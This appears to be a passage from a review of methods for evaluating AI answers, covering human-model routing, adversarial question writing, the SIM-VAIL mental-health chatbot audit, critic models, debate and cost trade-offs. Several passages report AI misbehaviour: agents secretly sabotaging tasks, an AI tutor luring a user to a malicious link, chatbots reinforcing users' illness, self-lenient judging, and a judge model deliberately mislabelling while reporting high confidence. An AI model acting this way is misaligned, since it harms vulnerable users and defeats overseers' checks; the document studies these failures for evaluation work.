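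Warnings and bonus pay did not prevent over-reliance on the judge. Raters saw an on-screen warning that the judge's output could be misleading. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their labels right, but those who saw the judge's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

The researchers then collected more ratings with evidence-only assistance to take majority verdicts. On the doubtful sentences, single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdicts were right 84.5% of the time. Combining these verdicts with the judge's labels for the other sentences gave the study's best result, 91.3%.

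Practice probably contributed to that figure as well as the evidence, because raters from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided single raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing with these practised raters gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with evidence, so the evidence no longer made a clear difference. Showing single raters everything, including the verdict and confidence, cut their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

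Practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves. The judge's advice was also worse relative to their own judgement, since its accuracy on the doubtful sentences was still 60.5%, which was 7 points below that of unpractised raters but 14 points below that of practised ones. How much practice improved majority verdicts is less clear. The later majority figure was 85.8%, but the paper gives the first round's as 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix.

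Every kind of help also made raters slower, so an evaluator with skilled raters could pay for more time without gaining accuracy. Physicians may resemble the practised raters in this respect, but Jain and colleagues did not test experts. Experts can also rely too much on a model. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, they deferred to an LLM judge more often on topics near their speciality than on topics within it.

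### Routing on other tasks

Jain also led a test on a wider range of tasks, with a much less encouraging result. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 items from nine sources for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). The items included factual questions, graduate-level science, reading comprehension, reasoning puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be pursuing a hidden aim. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and 420 Prolific workers with experience of checking AI systems gave three to five answers per item.

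The researchers left one set of factual questions out of the routing test because the model already answered 98.3% of them correctly. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the thresholds and tested routing on the other 952. The model was right on 68.9% of these, and the raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best of three routing rules reached 69.3%.

The gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four items. A study of this size would detect a real gain that small only about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with no gain. Depending on the rule and the kind of help, 93–99% of the items stayed with the model.

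One cause was that the raters could correct few of the model's mistakes. The model was wrong and the raters' majority right on only 8.9% of items. Even a perfect routing rule, which always picked whichever of the two was right, would have been right on only about 78% of items. When the model was wrong, the raters' majority was usually wrong too. The raters could also consult AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, and this may have made their mistakes more like the model's.

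The other cause was that the model's confidence did not identify the items in that 8.9%. On the deception transcripts the AUROC was about 0.50, so the model was as confident when wrong as when right. On a mixed set of 191 doubtful items, the best confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81. But a warning that the model is probably wrong is useful only if a person is more likely than the model to be right. On the 122 items that the researchers kept for testing, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the raters' majority 35.2%. By contrast, raters in the fact-checking study had beaten the judge on doubtful sentences by nearly 11 points.

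The two studies agree more closely where their tasks are similar. On 180 questions that required a web search, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found. The gain amounts to only three questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

Routing items by type might work better than routing them by the model's confidence. Xu and colleagues found that all 12 search questions that only people answered correctly needed a single lookup, while those that only the model answered correctly needed several facts in sequence. In one set of deception transcripts, people detected social manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing someone to reveal a researcher's email address, while the model detected technical threats, such as suspicious links. The researchers found these patterns after seeing the results, so a routing rule based on them would need a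 test on new items.

People did not detect every kind of deception well. In another set of transcripts, where an AI agent might be secretly sabotaging its task, their majority judgement was right 42.2% of the time and the model's 57.8%. About two thirds of those transcripts contained sabotage, so a rater who called every one suspicious would have been right more often than either.

### Two suggestions or many small questions

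Xu and colleagues also tried two ways to help people with the doubtful items. In *top-2 assistance*, raters saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In *subtask delegation*, the model split each item into smaller questions, nine on average, and answered them. Raters had to answer the questions on which the model's confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined all the answers into one. The table shows the number of correct answers on the 122 test items, with people's answers decided by majority vote.

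| Kind of item | Items | Model | People alone | Top-2 | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Reading a long text | 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Deception | 17 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Puzzles and very hard exam questions | 57 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 46 | 43 | 47 | 36 |

Top-2 assistance raised single raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from items the model had answered correctly, where raters improved by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance. On items the model had got wrong, raters still adopted its suggestions 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, though it is milder than in the fact-checking study, where raters did worse after seeing the verdict than they did alone.

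The suggestions also made voting less useful. Voting raised accuracy from 28.4% for single raters to 35.2% for the majority without suggestions, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% with them. Raters who see the same suggestions probably make the same mistakes, so a majority vote no longer corrects them. With evidence-only assistance, the fact-checkers' majority was still 9 points more accurate than single raters. Evaluators who plan to pool several raters' labels therefore have another reason to withhold the model's answer.

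Suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to verify, for example by pointing to the relevant part of a long story. They were harmful on tedious items, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where raters used them as a shortcut. Raters also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

Subtask delegation, in which a model splits an item into smaller questions and sends some of them to people, helped when the item consisted of independent lookups, as many search questions did. People, who received about one in 200 of the smaller questions, contributed almost nothing to the improvement on long texts. On deception, the method failed on all 17 items because the model split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question being asked about it. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model turned it into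 ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The evaluation of a health answer could fail in the same way if raters checked each fact but nobody asked whether the patient needed urgent care.

These results come from one small model and from raters without specialist training. Experts would probably do better on graduate-level science, where the raters lacked the knowledge to answer the smaller questions.

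### When experts have a queue

A fixed threshold doesn't change with how busy the experts are. This hardly matters in a one-off evaluation, since the company can have experts review the most doubtful answers first and stop when the money runs out. But if the chatbot answers patients all day and doubtful answers wait for a physician, each answer sent for review also delays those behind it in the queue.

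Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out when to send an answer to an expert if answers have to queue for review. If answers at a given confidence level are right with probability p, and a wrong answer has cost c, accepting one without review has an expected cost of c × (1 − p). It is best to send the answer to an expert only if that expected cost is more than the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the extra waiting. A longer queue raises the cost of waiting, so only more doubtful answers are worth sending.

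Suppose a wrong answer costs $200, a review costs $50 and each hour an answer waits costs $6, the same relative costs as in the paper's tests. The physician has a 35% chance of completing a review in any hour. If the last question of the day arrives when nobody is waiting, its answer will wait 1/0.35 − 1 = 1.9 hours on average. Sending it to the physician costs $50 + $11 = $61, which is worthwhile if the answer is less than 69% likely to be right. With five answers already waiting, the average wait is 6/0.35 − 1 = 16.1 hours and the cost is $147, so the answer should go to the physician only if it is less than 27% likely to be right. Earlier in the day the thresholds are lower still, because an extra review may also delay later answers.

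The company has to learn these probabilities from the physicians' labels, which exist only for answers it sent for review. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may start accepting every answer at that level, and it will then receive no labels that could correct an estimate that is too high. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy consistent with the labels so far. With no labels, that is zero, so the system sends more answers to experts early on and fewer as evidence accumulates.

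They tested the method in simulations with small Qwen models from Alibaba and measured confidence by how many of 20 answers agreed. On two sets of mathematics problems, agreement was a reasonable guide to accuracy. On medical exam questions it was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time, and accuracy barely varied below full agreement. On those questions, a system that took the agreement score at face value incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of the learning method. The simulations assumed that experts are always right, so they do not show how well the method works when physicians disagree.

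### When the model does better everywhere

As models improve, both terms in the gain from routing, s × (h − m), tend to shrink, because the model has fewer doubtful outputs and people have less of an advantage on them. The factual questions that Xu and colleagues left out are an example. On the 180 that would have been in the test set, the model was right 98.3% of the time and the raters' majority 81.7%. The model got three wrong, and people could have improved the result only if a routing rule had found those three.

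If the evaluator cannot find any group of outputs that people label more accurately than the model, the most accurate choice is to accept all of the model's labels. Yáñez and colleagues make a similar point, that a teammate who is never wrong gains nothing from a team. Both complementarity studies used judges much weaker than today's best, so their gains may already overstate what the same raters could add to a current model. Specialists are harder for a model to outperform than Prolific workers, but neither study measured how much harder.

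It would also become harder to tell whether that point had arrived. Suppose a model labels every answer correctly, while the experts who supply the reference labels are wrong on 5% of them. The model would score 95%. A second group of experts who made the same mistakes would score 100%, so the evaluator would conclude that doubtful answers should go to the experts. Jain and colleagues expect good reference labels to become increasingly difficult to collect for this reason.

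They nevertheless give several reasons to keep people involved. One is that people are the authority on what people want, which applies to whether an answer was helpful or considerate but not to whether a dose is correct. Another is that a model might deliberately mislabel outputs. Confidence-based routing would offer little protection against that, since the model could report high confidence in its wrong labels, so people would also need to check a random sample of the outputs.

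Jain left Google DeepMind in 2026 and co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims to build judges combining people and models. According to Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), the nonprofit has raised $6.5 million and has another $4.2 million pledged. It plans a public leaderboard that compares hybrid judges with models alone and with human reviewers, to find where human input is most valuable. The founders accept that models alone may be the best judges of other models.

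Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, told Bloomberg that the industry relies too much on general benchmarks, and compared this with declaring a drug safe without specifying the illness, dose and type of patient. The results of Xu and colleagues give some support to her criticism. When raters had no assistance, routing added 1.6 points on web-search questions and nothing on long texts or deception, but the overall gain of 0.4 points does not show this difference.

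## Adversarial models that look for failures

The methods described so far are for judging answers that a chatbot has already given. When serious mistakes are rare, experts can read thousands of answers without finding one, so evaluators also try to provoke mistakes deliberately. Models play three roles in this. A *target model* is the one people try to provoke into making mistakes. A *simulated user* is a model instructed to act as a difficult or vulnerable person talking to a chatbot. A *critic model* generates arguments against an answer to help a rater find its faults sooner. Researchers call all three adversarial, although only the first two yield new failures to examine, and a critic just helps people judge existing answers.

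### Writing questions to fool a model

*Challenge AI's Mind* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment in which 112 crowd workers tried to write sentences whose sentiment a classifier would misjudge. They made 555 attempts. Other workers then checked each apparent success, with at least five judgements per sentence, and confirmed 183 classifier failures.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, applied the same loop of writing, testing and verifying to reading comprehension:

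1. A worker reads a passage, writes a question about it and highlights the correct answer.
2. The target model answers. If its answer has enough words in common with the worker's, the model wins and the worker tries again.
3. Three other people answer each question meant for testing models. The question survives if at least one of them gives the same answer as its writer.

One study had workers write questions to beat three target models of increasing strength. It collected 12,000 questions against each model, for about $27,000 in all, or 75 cents a question. Workers beat the weakest model in 59% of attempts and the strongest in 44%. These questions need verification because a worker can also appear to beat a model with a question that is ambiguous or has the wrong answer attached. Between 12% and 17% of the questions failed this check, though some of these were probably valid but hard. For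 a medical chatbot, physicians would have to do the verifying, but they would read only the suspected failures.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform that repeats the loop in rounds, with a stronger target model each time. Failures then take more attempts to find. In later rounds of one of the datasets Dynabench built on, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowd workers produced a verified failure. That is more than ten attempts per failure, compared with about 2.3 for a writer who succeeds 44% of the time. Kiela and colleagues expected the work to increasingly require specialists who know where models tend to go wrong.

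*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) turned the loop into a game. Players wrote yes-or-no questions and earned five points when the model got one wrong, plus up to eight more for using suggested phrases. They lost points if other players' answers showed that a question was bad. The organisers retrained the model five times so that players could not keep exploiting the same weakness. Players wrote 144,682 questions at an average cost of $0.17 each, and 14,343 remained after the checks. The rewards had to balance difficulty against validity. When players began to see which of their questions had failed the checks, validators agreed with the players more often, but the questions also became easier for models.

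### Questions that are hard for only one model

A test made from one model's failures is unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of questions correctly and make independent mistakes. On a test that contains only questions A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although they are equally good.

Some of the difficulty is specific to one copy of a model. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained their target models on the same data with a different random starting point, the new copies gave exactly the right answer to 11–20% of the questions that the originals had failed. Different kinds of model also have different weaknesses. After training on all the collected questions, BERT did slightly better than RoBERTa on the questions written to fool RoBERTa, and RoBERTa did better on those written to fool BERT.

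Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how adversarial filtering affects model rankings. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy questions out of four existing datasets. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model, especially those built on the model that did the filtering. On one dataset, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score 33%. The scores were so close together that a few questions could change a model's rank. Human annotators had also disagreed on a disproportionate share of the remaining questions, so the rankings depended on the least certain labels. Phang and colleagues found similar but weaker evidence in two datasets that people had written against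 target models.

Questions that fool one model can also be hard for others. GPT-3 was much larger than the target model in the CommonsenseQA game, yet it answered only 52.9% of the questions correctly, barely better than chance. People scored 94.1%, and the best model of the time scored 70.2%. But such tests get easier as models improve. RoBERTa came close to human performance on the questions written to fool the weakest of Bartolo and colleagues' target models. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that question writers may concentrate on a few properties of the target model and over-represent rare events.

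One remedy is to use several targets with different designs, as Kiela and colleagues did. *WinoGAViL* (Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues, 2022) went further and ignored the target's results in the final selection, keeping every item that people solved well enough. Players chose a word that fitted some of a set of pictures, and earned a bonus for confusing the model only if three other players could mostly identify the right pictures. The final test held about 3,500 items and cost $2,000. The items were still hard for models, the best of which scored 52%, while people scored above 90%.

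### SIM-VAIL

People are slow at provoking a chatbot through a long conversation, and they tend to reuse the same few approaches. A simulated user can hold hundreds of conversations under controlled conditions. The most thorough example is SIM-VAIL, an audit of how chatbots treat people with mental-health problems, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, carried out as follows:

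1. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles. Each combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as having a false belief confirmed or coming to depend on the chatbot emotionally.
2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in conversation with nine chatbots, three times each, which gave 30 × 9 × 3 = 810 conversations. It tried to draw out harmful behaviour, but could not directly ask for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.
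3. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulating model judged that it had achieved its purpose. The median was eight turns.
4. LLM judges scored each turn and each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including a general score for concerning behaviour.
5. Doctors rated a sample of turns without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which chatbot had written the reply.

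Concerning behaviour was most severe with simulated psychosis and mania and least severe with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It tended to increase during a conversation, so a test of single replies would have missed much of it. The chatbot often did harm by being supportive when it shouldn't have been, for example by reassuring someone whose illness gets worse with reassurance. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five turns. Newer versions of chatbots generally did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models.

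Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Anthropic models had acted as both users and judges, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the audit of Claude with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9. That is still the lowest score, but the other chatbots' scores come from the audit run with Anthropic models, so they are not strictly comparable. In a separate check, models judging their own replies scored them more leniently than other judges did.

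### How SIM-VAIL used its doctors

The conversations contained 6,329 turns (a user's message and the chatbot's reply), far more than the doctors could read. Weilnhammer and colleagues chose 375, taking between 31 and 47 from each of the judge's ten score levels. Within each level they rotated through the vulnerabilities, aims and chatbots. A random sample might have contained too few turns at some score levels to test the judge there.

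Of the 375 turns, 270 received one rating, to cover as many turns as possible, and 105 received two or three, to measure how much doctors agree with each other. In total, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings in 31 sessions, which lasted a median of 22 minutes and paid $65 each. The ratings cost about $2,000 and took about 11 hours. Having a doctor rate every turn in the full dataset once, at the same pace and pay, would have cost about $26,000 and taken nearly 150 hours.

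| Comparison | What they rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-level judge and one doctor | Single turns | 0.49 (correlation) |
| Two doctors | Single turns | 0.41 (correlation) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as judges | Whole conversations | 0.91 (correlation) |
| Opus 4.5 and a psychiatrist on the research team | Whole conversations | 0.73 (intraclass correlation) |

Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. The judge's correlation with doctors (0.49) was higher than the correlation between doctors (0.41), but this difference is weak evidence because only 104 turns had ratings from two different doctors. The correlation between doctors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.56. The two AI judges that scored whole conversations agreed with each other far more closely than the turn-level judge agreed with doctors,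 though this may be partly because whole conversations are easier to score consistently.

A correlation of 0.49 looks low partly because individual doctors' ratings are noisy. If that noise is independent between doctors, the judge's correlation with the average of many doctors would be about 0.49 / √0.41, or 0.77. For estimating the average rating a single doctor would give, however, the squared correlation is only 0.24, so correcting the judge's scores with doctors' ratings would make each rating worth at most about 1.3 ratings used without the judge.

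Sampling evenly across score levels probably raised the correlation, because extreme cases are easier to tell apart than typical ones. It also means that the doctors' average rating does not describe the 810 conversations unless each score level is weighted by its share of all turns. The researchers subtracted each doctor's own average before computing the correlations, which removed differences in strictness. The correlations therefore show whether the judge and the doctors rated the same replies lower, but not whether a 7 from the judge is equivalent to a 7 from a doctor.

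The doctors' expertise was also broad rather than specialised. None of the ten who stated a specialty or type of practice named psychiatry. The psychiatrist who rated whole conversations had helped design the audit. The doctors did find the simulated users believable, rating their messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and calling only 1% clearly artificial.

Newer simulations are designed to make the user's behaviour more coherent. *SimAI* (2026) represents a patient as a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours and physical sensations, and different parts of the network become active as the conversation develops. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed its simulated patients and, on average, rated them more authentic than those produced by the comparison methods.

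### From failures found to a failure rate

Suppose a simulated user provokes a chatbot in 100 conversations, and physicians confirm harmful replies in 40 of them. The chatbot clearly has a problem, but the result gives no indication of how often it harms people in ordinary use. That rate is

overall failure rate = q × f + (1 − q) × g

where q is the share of real conversations that resemble the provoked ones, f is the failure rate in those conversations and g is the failure rate in all others. The test estimates f at 40%, with a confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%. If one real conversation in 10,000 is of this kind, it accounts for 40 failures per million conversations. If one in ten is, it accounts for 40,000. The test gives no information about q or g, and more provoked conversations would only make the estimate of f more precise.

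A developer whom Fu and colleagues interviewed saw two misclassified sentences that mentioned Trump, but could not tell whether the model misclassified 99% of such sentences or less than 1%. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest also keeping the sentences that the model classified correctly. That would show the failure rate among the sentences the workers wrote, but not how common such sentences are in real use.

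Even f may not carry over to real conversations, because the simulated users in SIM-VAIL planned their messages to draw out a failure, which most vulnerable people do not do. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor" because simulations cannot cover the full variety of real patients. The simulations have probably missed some kinds of harm, but the harms they did find could be less frequent in real conversations.

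Companies can estimate q from their own records. In an October 2025 post quoted by Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence. OpenAI cautioned that the figures were rough and the categories overlapped.

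A failure rate that looks negligible per message can still mean that many people are harmed. If 40% of replies to the messages suggesting psychosis or mania were harmful, that would be 40 in every million replies. If instead 40% of the affected users received a harmful reply in a given week, that would be 224,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The absolute failure rate is also unclear from a relative improvement alone. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental-health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, which could mean a fall from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%.

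The mix of users in an audit can also change how chatbots rank. Suppose chatbot A fails in 10% of conversations with depressed users and 60% of those with manic users, while chatbot B fails in 25% of both. In an audit with equal numbers of each, A fails 35% of the time and looks worse than B. If 90% of real users in this group are depressed and the rest are manic, A fails only 15% of the time and is the safer choice. SIM-VAIL gives its 30 user profiles equal weight, and the chatbots it tested differed in which users they handled badly.

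An evaluator who wants to estimate a failure rate needs a sample of real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) checked risk estimates from test sets against 20,000 conversations between real users and Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. An LLM judge can sort such conversations for stratified sampling, so that experts read more of the suspicious ones.

Very rare failures may not appear even in a large sample. A question that produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost always look safe if the evaluator asks it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each question's probability of producing a given bad behaviour instead of recording whether the behaviour occurred. They found that the highest probability in a set of questions rises predictably as the set grows, and used this to forecast risks for up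 to a thousand times as many questions as they tested. The forecast applies to real use only if the tested questions resemble those that users ask.

Failures provoked by an adversarial model are useful even when nobody knows how often they occur. One confirmed case proves that a failure is possible, and developers can fix it and test the next version for it.

### Critic models

A critic model reads a question and an answer and points out what is wrong with the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Like the organisers of GAP, the researchers planted errors so they would know what a good reviewer should find. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, described each one, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries. They then compared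 several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the contractors rated highly.

The critic found substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Its advantage was smaller on natural errors, where raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot, so results on them overstate how much a critic would add in ordinary reviews.

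The critic also raised more false alarms than people did. It reported some bugs that did not exist and flagged trivial issues. A longer critique is more likely to include the real problem but also false ones, so the evaluator has to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch more real problems.

McAleese and colleagues then gave reviewers the critic's comments as a first draft. The reviewers wrote much more thorough critiques than they did alone, but no more thorough than the critic's own. This was partly because they often kept or deleted the critic's comments but seldom added new ones, so they rarely caught what the critic had missed. Their critiques were more accurate than the critic's because they deleted false complaints.

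The critic could also help identify answers that needed a second review. McAleese and colleagues ran it on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic found a problem, second raters who read its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. Second raters who saw no critique lowered ratings by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers. However, the critic both selected the answers and wrote the critiques, so some of the difference may come from raters who trusted it too much.

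Critiques make raters more thorough, but they don't save time, because a rater has to read and check the critique as well as the answer. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, every kind of help made raters slower.

### Debate

A single critic can mislead a rater who cannot check its claims. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's false claims. Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer that is right half the time.

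In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Under consultancy, accuracy fell most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, among people who began with mainstream beliefs and had a consultant who disagreed with them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often. A more capable critic could therefore mislead judges more if it argues for the wrong side.

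*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest study with human judges. It involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that few laypeople know well. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read at most 600 words per debate. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

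The improvement is less impressive than it looks because judges who became confused and guessed between the two possible answers would also have risen from 41.3% to 50%. With roughly 100 people in each condition, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or than the final accuracy under consultancy. The COVID-19 result is less open to this objection because those judges started well above 50%.

Combining judges helped more. When small groups voted after the debate, with confident members' votes given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy further. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges, so less confident verdicts could be sent to an expert.

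Debate is less reliable when the judge is an LLM. When the judges' instructions didn't assign them a particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. But Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. Forcing three copies of the same model to reach a consensus made them less accurate, mainly because panels in which most judges started with the correct belief more often agreed on the wrong answer.

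*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate, but it studies a different task, in which a weaker AI judge labels a stronger model's answers for use in training. Whether debate helps may depend on what the debaters know. In earlier work reviewed by Carro and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when everyone had the same information. Another study they cite found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A physician who knows the subject as well as the debaters may therefore gain little from reading their arguments.

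## Cost and speed at equal accuracy

Most of the methods described so far need fewer expert labels because they buy something else, such as crowd votes or an LLM judge's labels. The fair way to compare their costs is to set a target, such as the precision of 400 physician labels, and count everything the company has to buy to reach it. Price per label is misleading because it ignores bias. At $50 each, 400 physician labels cost $20,000, which would buy a million LLM judge labels at $0.02 each, but no number of labels would remove the judge's bias.

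### The best mix of expert and cheap labels

Suppose the company wants to know the chatbot's error rate in continuing use. It can then treat the answers it collects as a sample and draw more whenever it needs them. A cheap rater labels M answers at price c, and physicians label n of the same answers at price C. If r is the correlation between the two sets of labels, the variance formula for tuned prediction-powered inference becomes

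variance = V × ((1 − r²)/n + r²/M)

where V is the variance of a single physician label. In the cheapest mix, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whichever labels it buys. A dollar spent on physicians reduces it by V(1 − r²)/(n²C), and a dollar spent on cheap labels by Vr²/(M²c). Setting these equal gives the best ratio of expert to cheap labels:

n/M = √( ((1 − r²)/r²) × (c/C) )

To match the precision of n₀ physician labels used alone, the company needs n = n₀ × (1 − r² + r² × n/M).

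For a judge that costs $0.02 a label and has a correlation of 0.6, the ratio is √(0.64/0.36 × 0.02/50) = 0.027, or one physician label for every 37 or 38 judge labels. Matching the accuracy of 400 physician labels then takes 400 × (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.027), or about 260 physician labels. The table compares this mix with one that uses a crowd worker at $1 a label, and repeats both with a correlation of 0.3.

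| Cheap rater | Correlation | Physician labels | Cheap labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 400 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Judge at $0.02 | 0.6 | 260 | 9,700 | $13,200 |
| Crowd at $1 | 0.7 | 232 | 1,610 | $13,200 |
| Judge at $0.02 | 0.3 | 366 | 5,760 | $18,400 |
| Crowd at $1 | 0.3 | 380 | 850 | $19,900 |

Using the judge costs the same overall as using the crowd, although each crowd label costs 50 times as much as a judge label. Physicians account for most of the cost in both cases. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives the earlier limit on a judge's usefulness as a minimum number of expert labels, n₀(1 − r²). With this judge the minimum is 256, so even a free judge would save less than $400 more. Raising the judge's correlation would save far more than lowering its price. An increase from 0.60 to 0.64 would offset a tenfold rise in the judge's cost.

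The crowd's result depends on one worker per answer being enough to reach a correlation of 0.7. If reaching that correlation took a vote of nine workers, at $9 an answer, the best mix would cost about $20,400, and the company would do better to use physicians alone.

Using the judge saves 34% at any target standard error, because halving the standard error requires four times as many labels of every kind.

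### When the correlation is low

With a correlation of 0.3, the judge saves 8% and the crowd less than 1%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found only weaker correlations when it tested whether models' predictions of survey answers could replace some human respondents. Replacing even a tenth of them required a correlation of about 0.32, but the highest in the data was 0.26.

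The company also has to guess the correlation before it buys the labels. If it plans for 0.6 and the true figure is 0.3, its 260 physician labels and 9,700 judge labels will give an estimate only as precise as 285 physician labels alone would, with a confidence interval about 18% wider than planned. Kim therefore recommends a pilot study. The company can also use the pilot to calculate kappa, which more evaluators know. In simulations by Arawjo, a judge was not worth using below an r² of 0.2, which corresponded to a kappa of about 0.43.

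With a poor correction method, using a judge can take more human labels than using no judge. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and tested model. They corrected the results using each judge's error rates. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than a random sample without a judge. In the best case, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, working without a judge would have taken 1.45 times as many human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet correcting its judgements would have taken four times as many human labels as using no judge. On questions with images, no pair saved any labels.

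For the six useful pairs, using the judge saved money once a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. For the other 50 pairs, it would not save money at any label price. This is partly because of the error-rate formula. Tuned prediction-powered inference, by contrast, can give a bad judge almost no weight.

### Cost-optimal active evaluation

The best mix above has physicians label answers at random. *Cost-optimal active evaluation* also chooses which answers they read, taking account of both prices. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, first derive the best fixed share of answers to send to the expensive rater:

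share = √( (c/C) × E / (V − E) )

Here E is the mean squared difference between the cheap rater's score and the expert's. If the evaluator first recalibrates the judge, so that its score equals the average expert label for answers it rated the same way, E is (1 − r²)V and the ratio is the same as before. The judge in the earlier example disagreed with physicians on 7.5% of answers, so without recalibration E is 0.075, while V is 0.082. The best mix would then cost about $18,500 instead of $13,200.

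The active version sends each answer to the expert with a probability proportional to the judge's expected error on it (the square root of the expected squared error). Answers above a certain level of uncertainty always go to the expert. The evaluator then corrects for the unequal probabilities with inverse-probability weighting.

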